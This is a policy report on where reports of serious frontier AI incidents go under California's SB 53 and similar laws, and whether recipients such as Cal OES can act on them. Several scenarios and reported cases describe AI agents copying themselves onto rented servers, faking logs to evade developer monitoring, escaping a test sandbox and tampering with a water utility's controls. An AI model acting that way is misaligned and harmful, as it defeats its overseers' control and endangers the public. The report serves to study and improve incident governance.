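# Where reports of serious frontier AI incidents go, and whether the recipients can act on them

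## From detection to response: the steps an incident report passes through

An AI incident report is a notice to a public body that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did, usually filed by the company that developed the system. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed incident reports for decades, but the practice is newer among AI developers. The European Union included reporting duties in its AI Act in 2024, California followed in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have their own laws. The state laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The closest EU term is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A reportable event is called a "critical safety incident" in the state laws and a "serious incident" in the EU.

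An incident report can limit harm only if someone acts on it. First, someone has to detect the event, recognise it as reportable and send the report. The public body named in the law (the recipient) then has to assess the report and pass it to a body with the power, skills and staff to limit the harm (the responder). The responder then has to act. A recipient that is also the responder does not need to pass the report on, but few of the bodies that AI laws name could do everything a serious incident might call for.

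### Where the chain can break

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's network onto rented cloud servers. Who would notice, whose job would it be to respond, and what law would let anyone shut the copies down?

Incidents are hard to detect, even though developers run automated monitors in layers. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine flagged conversations, and developers periodically review the logs for anything the filters missed (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). People still catch many incidents that monitors miss. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found that humans reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud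 services. Those were operational incidents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how dangerous events are detected.

A developer's monitors also cover only its own systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies that deploy or host agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, may never see the agents' downstream effects. In the self-copying case, the developer might see odd network traffic while the cloud company sees an unfamiliar customer using a lot of computing power, so neither would have all the evidence. The breach of July 2026 likewise involved two companies, OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

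Someone must then recognize that the event qualifies as a serious incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten incidents against a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, but less well for harms that build up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image alone scores as a modest harm, so applying a rule to one incident at a time leaves out their combined harm.

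For emergencies, the bigger problem is that most reporting triggers in the EU and Californian rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help with a biological weapon, or discover that thieves have copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and be unable to learn whether anyone was harmed. The self-copying model presents the same problem. In California, a loss of control is reportable under that heading only once it has caused death or bodily injury, although a separate heading covers some models that deceive their developers. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

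A developer that recognises an incident may still report it late, vaguely or not at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies legal uncertainty and fear of liability as among the most common reasons for not reporting. Loose definitions also make it easier for reluctant companies to avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some denied that the defects existed or that they were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same defects. Overlapping rules hinder reporting too. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements between them.

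The recipient then has to judge whether the report matters, and how much. That takes people who understand the technology and are at work when the report arrives. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal technical body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, and that state governments have even fewer resources. Even expert staff would need criteria for judging how serious an incident is. One of the gravest kinds is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response.

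Onward transmission, the passing of a report from its recipient to another body, falls into a gap between two kinds of research. Wei and Heim follow a report as far as information sharing, publication, audit and regulatory action, but do not cover emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts with how to contain an AI system that has escaped control, and does not cover detection or verification. The law can also leave onward transmission optional. SB 53, in the text on the website Counsel Stack, permits state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government or other state agencies, but does not require them to.

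Last, the responder needs the means to act. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power supply, factories and robots as things an escaped system would depend on and a response would therefore have to reach. Mengesha and colleagues examined government capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and judged whether the response to a given scenario could do without it. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were needed and had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. Biological and cyber incidents looked more manageable, because existing institutions could do part of the work. These results come from a pilot in which a small team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

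### Who receives a report, and who could act on it

The main recipients under the AI laws are these:

- Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which links to its reporting portal from the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* (the centre is Cal-CSIC for short).
- New York's Department of Financial Services, a regulator of banks and insurers.
- Illinois's state emergency management agency.
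- The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.
- Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies in EU countries that check products.

In the EU, reports about systemic-risk models go to the AI Office, and reports about "high-risk" systems, such as some used in health care, go to national authorities, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

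Most of the powers that could limit an AI harm lie with other bodies.

| What could limit the harm | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Restricting a model or switching it off | The developer, for a model on its own servers; a regulator with powers over the product can order it |
| Taking down servers or cutting off rented computing | The cloud or hosting company; courts and police can compel it |
| Arresting a suspect and seizing equipment | Police and prosecutors |
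| Securing a power, water or other utility | The utility's operator, with help from a cybersecurity agency |
| Isolation, treatment and other public health measures | Local, state and national health authorities |
| Warning the public | Emergency management agencies, police and health authorities |

Some US regulators already have relevant powers. Gailmard and colleagues name the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can use recall and enforcement powers against unsafe or deceptive products that contain AI. But these powers apply to products, so recalling a medical device may not affect the general model inside it, which may also be running in many other products.

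The developer can usually act faster than any agency and needs no report to do so, though not all developers seem ready. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers, and only about half indicated a dedicated process for incident response. Government matters most once the harm has left the developer's servers, as with stolen weights running elsewhere, an intrusion at a water plant or a pathogen in someone's garage. The right responder then depends on the kind of harm and very little on the model involved. An emergency agency such as Cal OES is therefore a more sensible first recipient than it might appear, because it routinely warns the public and coordinates other agencies. It still has to quickly find the agency that can reach the plant or the patient.

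### Reports for learning and notices for emergencies

People who call for AI incident reporting often want one of two quite different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes the case for reporting as a way to learn from incidents. Its model is the "adverse event" system for medicines and vaccines. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and an agency searches the accumulated reports over months for patterns that no single case would show.

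Bommasani and colleagues expect such a system for AI to have several benefits. Regulators would hear of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Companies would have reason to fix faults before they became expensive, and would work from the same facts as the government. The burden would be modest, because a company files only when something has happened. They acknowledge that reading reports takes money. By one estimate, administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years. They also acknowledge that people underreport even where the law requires a report, as experience with vaccine reactions suggests. They advise beginning with a narrow list of harms, combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and sharing reports with agencies that have authority in the relevant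 field.

A system of this kind can work slowly, and it benefits from collecting a wide range of reports, including near misses, because they are so common. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), which Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. It also helps if the recipient cannot punish anyone. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim attribute part of its success to being run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The same approach does not always work as well, and a railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

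An emergency notice has to go out within minutes or days, on thin evidence, with the name and phone number of a person to call back. The root cause can follow later. The notice should go to an operations centre, where staff are on duty day and night to alert responders. Anonymity, which is useful in aviation reporting, would get in the way here, and so would a recipient chosen for its lack of power. Bommasani and colleagues list the quick passing of information among the benefits of adverse event reporting, but they don't propose a deadline or a contact point that is staffed at night.

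It is unclear whether one channel can serve both learning and emergency response. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which covers both purposes. Yet the law requires a 24-hour notice for imminent danger as well as its ordinary 15-day report, so its drafters evidently saw some difference. Wei and Heim found that systems with two goals are rare in practice because the goals tend to call for opposite designs, although the goals they contrast are learning and accountability. For grave incidents they suggest phased reports, with a first notice soon after discovery and the details later. That looks like the most promising compromise for AI, provided the first notice goes to somebody who will read it the same night.

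Few governments have made much progress on incident reporting or emergency response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in emergency response. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that call for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

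### Who should report what, to whom and when

Current laws put the duty to report incidents mainly on developers and, for some systems in the EU, on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help anyone else report, although the people affected may be the only ones who notice some diffuse harms.

There is less agreement about what to report. The EU defines an incident by harm that has already happened. Some researchers want every incident and near miss reported, which would reveal small harms that add up but could also give the recipient more reports than it can handle. People also disagree about whether one fault that recurs across many users counts as one incident or many. These disputes reflect a deeper disagreement about what reports are for. The European Commission's template requires little about causes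 at first and leaves the full explanation to a final report, whereas the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wants detailed categories of cause from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the reporter marks key facts as known, estimated or unknown and sends updates under the same reference number. They designed it for analysis, but it would also work well for a hurried first notice.

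Even the dates in a report can be ambiguous, because the Commission's form has fields for when an incident started, was detected and ended, but doesn't define these terms. The end could be the day engineers repaired the system or the day the harm stopped, and the difference matters considerably to a responder.

Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems omits the question of which public body should receive a report and what it should be able to do next. Legislators had to answer that question, and California's chose the state's emergency agency as the recipient.

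## California: the 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in July 2025, the bill would still have sent incident reports to the state's Attorney General. By the committee's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators had changed the recipient to Cal OES. Governor Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

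The duty to report applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, regardless of revenue. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could matter for incidents in military or intelligence work. Cal OES may let developers report under an equivalent federal rule instead.

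### What counts as a critical safety incident

Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | Harm required | Example that does not qualify under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | Thieves copy the weights but have not yet hurt anyone |
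| A catastrophic risk materialises | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that causes $900 million of damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | A model copies itself to rented servers and hurts nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | A model fakes its logs in a test designed to provoke that behaviour |

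"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident, while doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
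- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The condition about human oversight leaves out much serious misuse. At an Assembly hearing in August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of the AI company Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model against 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but people ran the campaign. If a similar campaign shut down hospital computers across a state and cost billions of dollars, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Because the harm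 must come from a single incident, a fraud that took small sums from a million people also might not qualify if each theft counted separately.

For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough to trigger a report. Property damage triggers one only if it exceeds $1 billion and meets the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what their employer has to report.

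Only the deception heading can produce a report before any harm occurs, so its exact meaning matters. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or another company, and must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took that exception to cover the hacking test that OpenAI was running when its models broke out in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) points out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The test therefore seems to fall outside the exception's wording.

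Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat, and it is hard to say what any one incident has shown. They also object to the general approach, because a developer has to know how dangerous an incident was before it has any duty to report, and finding that out is much of the point of reporting.

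Cal OES appears to read the definition strictly. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for its Homeland Security Division, told legislators in August that the July breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

In the previous section's test case, where a model copies itself to rented servers, the duty to report can depend on whether the model deceived the developer. If it faked its activity logs to get out, the developer would probably have to report, since evading the developer's control is one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. If it used network access that an engineer had left open by mistake, the developer would probably not have to report unless somebody got hurt, even though the danger to everyone else might be the same.

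This narrowness was partly a late compromise. In a press release on the California Senate website, Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gave weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of what developers would report. In September the committee listed changes made to address opposition, including the narrowing of some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Newsom has since used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask for recommendations on a definition that covers more losses of control.

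### Four items, within 15 days

Section 22757.13, in the text on Counsel Stack, lists what a report must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could cover the four required items in a paragraph. It would not have to identify the model, say whether the harm was continuing, list the other authorities it had alerted or give an engineer's phone number. Cal OES could presumably ask for such details on its form, since the four items appear to be a minimum. But the section gives Cal OES no express power to demand answers, and authorises it to adopt regulations only about equivalent federal rules.

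Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about an incident like the July breach: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, how quickly it alerted the victims, and whether any of the harm is continuing. The last question would be the most urgent for a responder, and it would be easy to add to the form.

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury, so the period probably does not begin when the developer discovers the theft. Suppose a developer discovers on March 3 that a model's weights have been stolen. On April 20 someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a nurse, and on May 10 the developer learns that its model was involved. Its report is due on May 25, almost twelve weeks after it discovered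 the theft. By then the police and the hospital would have known about the attack for a month, though perhaps not about the model.

If the developer learns more after filing, it may send an amended report but does not have to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a separate rule requires the developer to tell police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A slow deadline is easier to defend for incidents without that urgency. Arnold and Llerena, who criticise much else in the law, accept relaxed timelines for many incidents so that engineers can concentrate on containing the problem. Where fast reporting would interfere with that work, they suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account once the incident is over. SB 53 provides for amended reports but not for an early notice to Cal OES, so the agency could first learn of an incident on day 15.

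Developers file their reports through the Cal OES portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public. The portal also takes summaries of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, which could help the agency prepare. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. SB 53 does not connect the portal to the State Warning Center, Cal OES's operations centre.

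Cal OES must then review the developer's report, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The law sets no deadline or criteria for the review and does not require Cal OES to reply to the developer.

### What Cal OES may do with a report

After reviewing a report, Cal OES "may transmit" it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Attorney General has the same option. Neither has to forward a report, and there is no deadline or procedure for doing so, even if the report describes dozens of deaths.

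The sender's only duty when passing a report on is to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The provision covers the risks of transmitting a report and does not require anyone to weigh the risks of holding it back, though an official could reasonably treat public safety as a reason to send it quickly.

The list of permitted recipients also leaves out many likely responders, including county health departments, city police forces, private utilities and cloud companies. Cal OES could presumably warn a water company about an attack without forwarding the developer's report, and in an obvious emergency it surely would. In a less obvious case, an official worried about trade secrets might want legal advice first, which could take days.

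Cal OES must also restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears next to the provision on large developers' periodic summaries, but its wording seems broad enough to cover incident reports that involve internal use. SB 53 does not list the summaries among the documents Cal OES may transmit. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions in state laws confusing, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased, and information about those models may matter most for national security.

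Even if Cal OES concludes from a report that a model is still dangerous, SB 53 gives it no power to order the developer to switch the model off, restrict its use, preserve evidence or let an inspector in. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends changes that include a power to order an emergency shutdown.

The law comes closest to imposing a duty to respond through the safety framework that each large developer must publish and comply with. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised to suspend a dangerous model but kept it running, the Attorney General could sue, though it would be harder to bring a case against a company that had promised very little.

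The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report an incident. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face one, with revenue of $500 million, and a trivial sum for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the law. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and nothing requires Cal OES to tell the Attorney General about a late or missing report.

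The Attorney General can also act under other laws. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). He sued about four months after the breach became public, which was too late to limit that incident, though the suit might deter others.

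SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Cal OES is not one of these recipients, although California's older whistleblower law may protect some disclosures to it. An engineer who believes that an employer has hidden an incident therefore has good reason to go to the Attorney General, who may pass the warning to other state agencies but does not have to.

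### Confidential reports and an annual summary

Incident reports, large developers' risk summaries and employees' reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The California Legislature explained that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The concern is sensible when a report describes an unpatched software flaw or a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid.

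As KQED pointed out, reporting an incident to Cal OES does not inform the public. A hospital that uses the same model might never hear of the report, and an outside researcher could not check whether Cal OES had acted on it. After the July breach, outside experts quickly found the important questions in the facts that the two companies had published. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to share information with the public and with vulnerable companies where appropriate.

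From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about employees' warnings.

These reports may not reveal much, because very few companies train frontier models and an incident grave enough to meet the definition would be easy to recognise from almost any description. If there were only one or two incidents in a year, Cal OES might be able to publish little more than the number. The law also doesn't require it to say how long its reviews took or whether it passed any reports on, although this information would help legislators judge the system without exposing trade secrets.

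### Staff, skills and triage

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many people review AI reports, what it spends on the work or how many reports it received in 2026. It may well have received none. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for a report when the law passed. Mission Local also quoted her as saying that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Zero reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that developers were reading the definition narrowly, or that one of them had broken the law. Without the power to inspect developers' records, Cal OES would struggle to tell which.

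Cal-CSIC gathers intelligence about cyber threats, coordinates incident response and supports critical infrastructure operators, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). A new AI cyber defence programme within Cal-CSIC, announced in August, will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. The governor also directed agencies to give local governments and infrastructure operators better access to advanced defences, and to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency.

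This expertise would be directly useful if a model attacked a water utility, but less so for judging whether a model had deceived its developer or how much a chatbot had helped someone grow a pathogen. Cal-CSIC's ordinary workload may also grow, because federal support for state cybersecurity is shrinking. Federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had monitored threats around the clock for thousands of state and local governments at no direct cost to them, ended in late 2025.

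Cal OES has at least begun to add people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, has since joined the agency. That report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), lists triage, the sorting of incident information by urgency and importance, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also says the state will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents. The report came out more than ten months after the law took effect and still treats triage as a choice for California to make.

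The two problems are related, because good triage depends on the information the form collects. A duty officer would first want to know whether the harm was still going on and whether the developer could stop it alone. The officer would then call public health officials if a biological weapon was involved, or the victims and the hosting company if a model was attacking computers. A developer could complete all four required items without giving this information, though a conscientious one would probably include it in its description. Adding a few tick boxes and a phone number to the form would help a great deal, and Cal OES could probably do that without new legislation.

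### An emergency agency as the recipient

Cal OES has some advantages over the other candidates. Its director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, is also the state's Homeland Security Advisor, so a grave report could quickly reach someone with contacts in policing and security, and the office already has a cybersecurity centre. Neither the Attorney General's office nor the Department of Technology, which SB 53 assigns to review some of its definitions, has the same responsibility for coordinating disaster response.

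Cal OES also does not prosecute anyone, which probably encourages reporting, since fear of liability is a common reason for silence in other industries. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, a developer would have had to report to the same office that could sue it. However, nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using an incident report in a lawsuit.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports go to a state agency with limited powers, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. They expect the federal government to take the lead on threats to national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to do so. This is a good reason to send the gravest reports to the federal government as well, but a weaker reason not to have a state recipient, because the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law and someone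 has to receive the reports in the meantime.

A general emergency agency also has many other duties. During a bad wildfire, a short, ambiguous report about a model's behaviour in testing would compete with the fire for staff attention. A specialist AI regulator would be less likely to put the report aside and better able to tell a strange test result from an early sign of disaster. It would still need a way to reach the police, hospitals and utilities that Cal OES already works with.

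Cal OES seems a defensible choice to receive reports of urgent incidents, but a somewhat odd one for learning from incidents over time, which needs technical analysts more than emergency planners. Yet under SB 53 it mainly receives the less urgent 15-day reports. When an incident threatens someone's life, the developer must notify a suitable authority of its choice within 24 hours, and it need not choose Cal OES.

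## California: the 24-hour warning to police or public safety agencies

Under section 22757.13(c)(2) of SB 53, a developer that finds that a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This is the only part of SB 53 that could get an official warning to anyone within a day, but it is a single sentence and leaves a great deal for the developer to decide. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

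### The wording

The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the imminent risk, which may be some time after it discovers the incident. Suppose a model that has escaped its developer's control injures a factory worker on Monday, and on Thursday the developer's engineers realise that the model can also reach the machines at a second factory. The disclosure is due on Friday, but it would be due later if the developer had investigated more slowly.

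The risk has to be of death or physical injury, so an attack that was about to destroy a bank's records would not count, however much it cost. SB 53 does not define "imminent", so it is unclear whether a pathogen that somebody could release in three weeks would qualify.

The sentence also does not specify what the developer has to disclose. The four items in the previous section are part of the Cal OES reporting form, so a short voicemail to a police station might satisfy the 24-hour requirement. Nobody has to acknowledge the message, and the developer does not have to call again if the danger grows.

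According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the developer must warn "an authority" that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", so one authority is enough. Police forces and public safety agencies qualify if they have jurisdiction, and the word "including" before them suggests that other bodies, such as a county health department, would also qualify. Cal OES presumably counts as a public safety agency, so the developer could choose it, but does not have to tell it within the 24 hours. SB 53 does not list suitable authorities or name an official who could advise on the choice, so the developer has to decide which authority is appropriate, and a court could later disagree.

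The sentence's closing words, "and as required by law", most likely mean that the disclosure must comply with other laws, such as privacy laws. A developer could argue that they limit the duty to authorities it must already notify under another law, but then the sentence would add almost nothing.

The choice of recipient can also affect whether the information stays private and whether the state counts the incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES from the Public Records Act. If a developer tells a city police department instead, the department would need some other legal ground for keeping the disclosure private, and SB 53 wouldn't require it to pass the information to Cal OES. Cal OES's annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so a serious emergency reported only to the police could be missing from the state's count.

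### Whether the developer still owes the 15-day report

The duty to report to Cal OES within 15 days is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and published summaries of the law differ on what that means. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, a developer has 15 days unless the incident presents an imminent threat, "in which case" it must report to law enforcement within 24 hours. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also uses "unless". If the 24-hour report replaces the 15-day report, Cal OES might never receive a report of the most dangerous incidents.

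Other summaries, including CalMatters (2025) and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describe the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for telling the state. That isn't the rule in the statute, though it might well be a better one.

The developer probably owes both the 24-hour warning and the 15-day report. The 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident", and a developer can easily obey both rules. "Subject to" would then mean only that a developer cannot use the 15-day deadline to justify waiting when lives are at risk. The Legislature also declared that it wanted public authorities to learn promptly of ongoing and emerging risks, and leaving the agency that reviews incidents uninformed about the worst ones would be odd. Still, the bill analysis is decent evidence of what some legislators thought they were voting for, and a developer reluctant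 to file both could cite it, though a cautious one will file both.

### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

A more serious problem is that the 24-hour duty applies only once there is a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have happened already, so a developer may have no duty to warn the authorities of a danger until someone has been harmed.

| Danger, with nobody hurt so far | Does the 24-hour duty apply? | Why |
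|---|---|---|
| An agent fakes its logs to get past its developer's monitoring and takes over machinery that could kill people | Probably | Deceiving the developer needs no earlier harm, if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An agent takes over the same machinery with a password that an engineer left exposed | No | Loss of control counts only once it causes death or bodily injury |
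| Thieves have a model's weights and are about to use them in an attack | No | Theft of weights counts only once it results in death or bodily injury |
| A user has nearly finished making a pathogen with a model's expert help | No | The catastrophic risk has not yet caused harm |
| A model acting alone has done more than $1 billion of damage in a cyberattack that now threatens hospital patients | Yes | The property damage has already made it a critical safety incident |
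| A user tells a chatbot about plans for a shooting | No | The plan fits none of the four kinds |

Davis Wright Tremaine's summary leaves deception off its list of critical safety incidents. A developer that relied on the summary would conclude that it didn't have to warn anybody until damage had occurred.

A court would probably apply the definition of a critical safety incident to the 24-hour rule, because the definition applies throughout the chapter. The rule still has a purpose if it is read this narrowly, since an incident that has injured one person can go on to endanger others. Many legislators may well have wanted warnings before anyone was hurt, and someone could argue that the phrase "imminent risk" shows the Legislature intended this, because it refers to future harm.

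In most of the cases in the table, the law does not require a warning, so the public would depend on the developer's willingness to give one.

### A water utility at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco finds that one of the company's agents has logged in to the control system of a water utility elsewhere in California and is changing the chlorine dose. Nobody has fallen ill. The company wants to help, although it has no duty to tell anyone that night unless the agent deceived it in the way SB 53 describes.

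If the agent runs on the company's own servers, the engineer can probably stop it within minutes. But the pumps may stay at the settings the agent left, so somebody at the plant needs to check them.

| Whom the developer could call | What it could do that night | Would it understand the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The utility | Switch to manual control, disconnect remote access, test the water, stop pumping | Yes, if the caller describes the equipment and the commands; it needs to know very little about AI |
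| Local police | Send an officer to the plant, wake a manager, help confirm that the warning is genuine | As suspected sabotage, yes; the technical details, probably not |
| The FBI | Open an investigation, preserve evidence, look for other victims | A computer intrusion, yes; an agent with no human attacker behind it would be less familiar |
| Cal OES | Alert county emergency managers and state water officials, bring in its cybersecurity staff, help warn the public | The water emergency, yes; the agent's behaviour, only if the right person is available |
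| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Advise on securing the control system, warn other utilities with similar equipment | The control system, yes; the agent's behaviour, less certainly |

The utility should get the first call, because only its staff can quickly make the water safe again. Yet that call might not satisfy SB 53, even if the 24-hour duty applied. A privately owned water company is hardly "an authority", and a city's water department is probably not one in the sense the law intends. The developer could comply by leaving a message with the local police at 1 a.m. the following night, when people could already have been drinking the water for almost a day.

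Reaching the utility may be difficult. The engineer might have only a network address and not know who owns the pumps. A small utility may have only one operator on call, who may be asleep at home. The operator may suspect a hoax, since a stranger who calls at night and asks a plant to disconnect its controls sounds like an attacker. Dialling 911 from San Francisco would normally reach the city's own dispatchers, who would have to find the dispatchers near the plant.

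For these reasons, Cal OES's State Warning Center looks like the best second call. It should be able to find the right county, and an operator is more likely to believe the state than an unknown technology company. The AI reporting portal would be a poor substitute because the Cal OES page that links to it gives no separate instructions for imminent danger.

The FBI and CISA become more important once the water is safe, particularly if the agent has been inside other plants. Cal OES can also help at that stage. It says it offers the state's public entities free enrolment in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives it a way to reach publicly owned utilities that have joined.

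The caller's wording would matter almost as much as the choice of agency. Most duty officers can act on a message that an intruder has remote control of the chlorine pumps at a named plant. They could do much less with a message that a frontier model has exhibited loss of control, even though that wording is closer to the language of the law.

### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

The best evidence on how a developer makes this kind of decision comes from a case involving a dangerous user. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. SB 53's reporting duties would not have covered the case even after the deaths, because there were fewer than 50 casualties and the law's list of model behaviours does not include a chatbot's conversations about gun violence.

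OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, which it required for a referral. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

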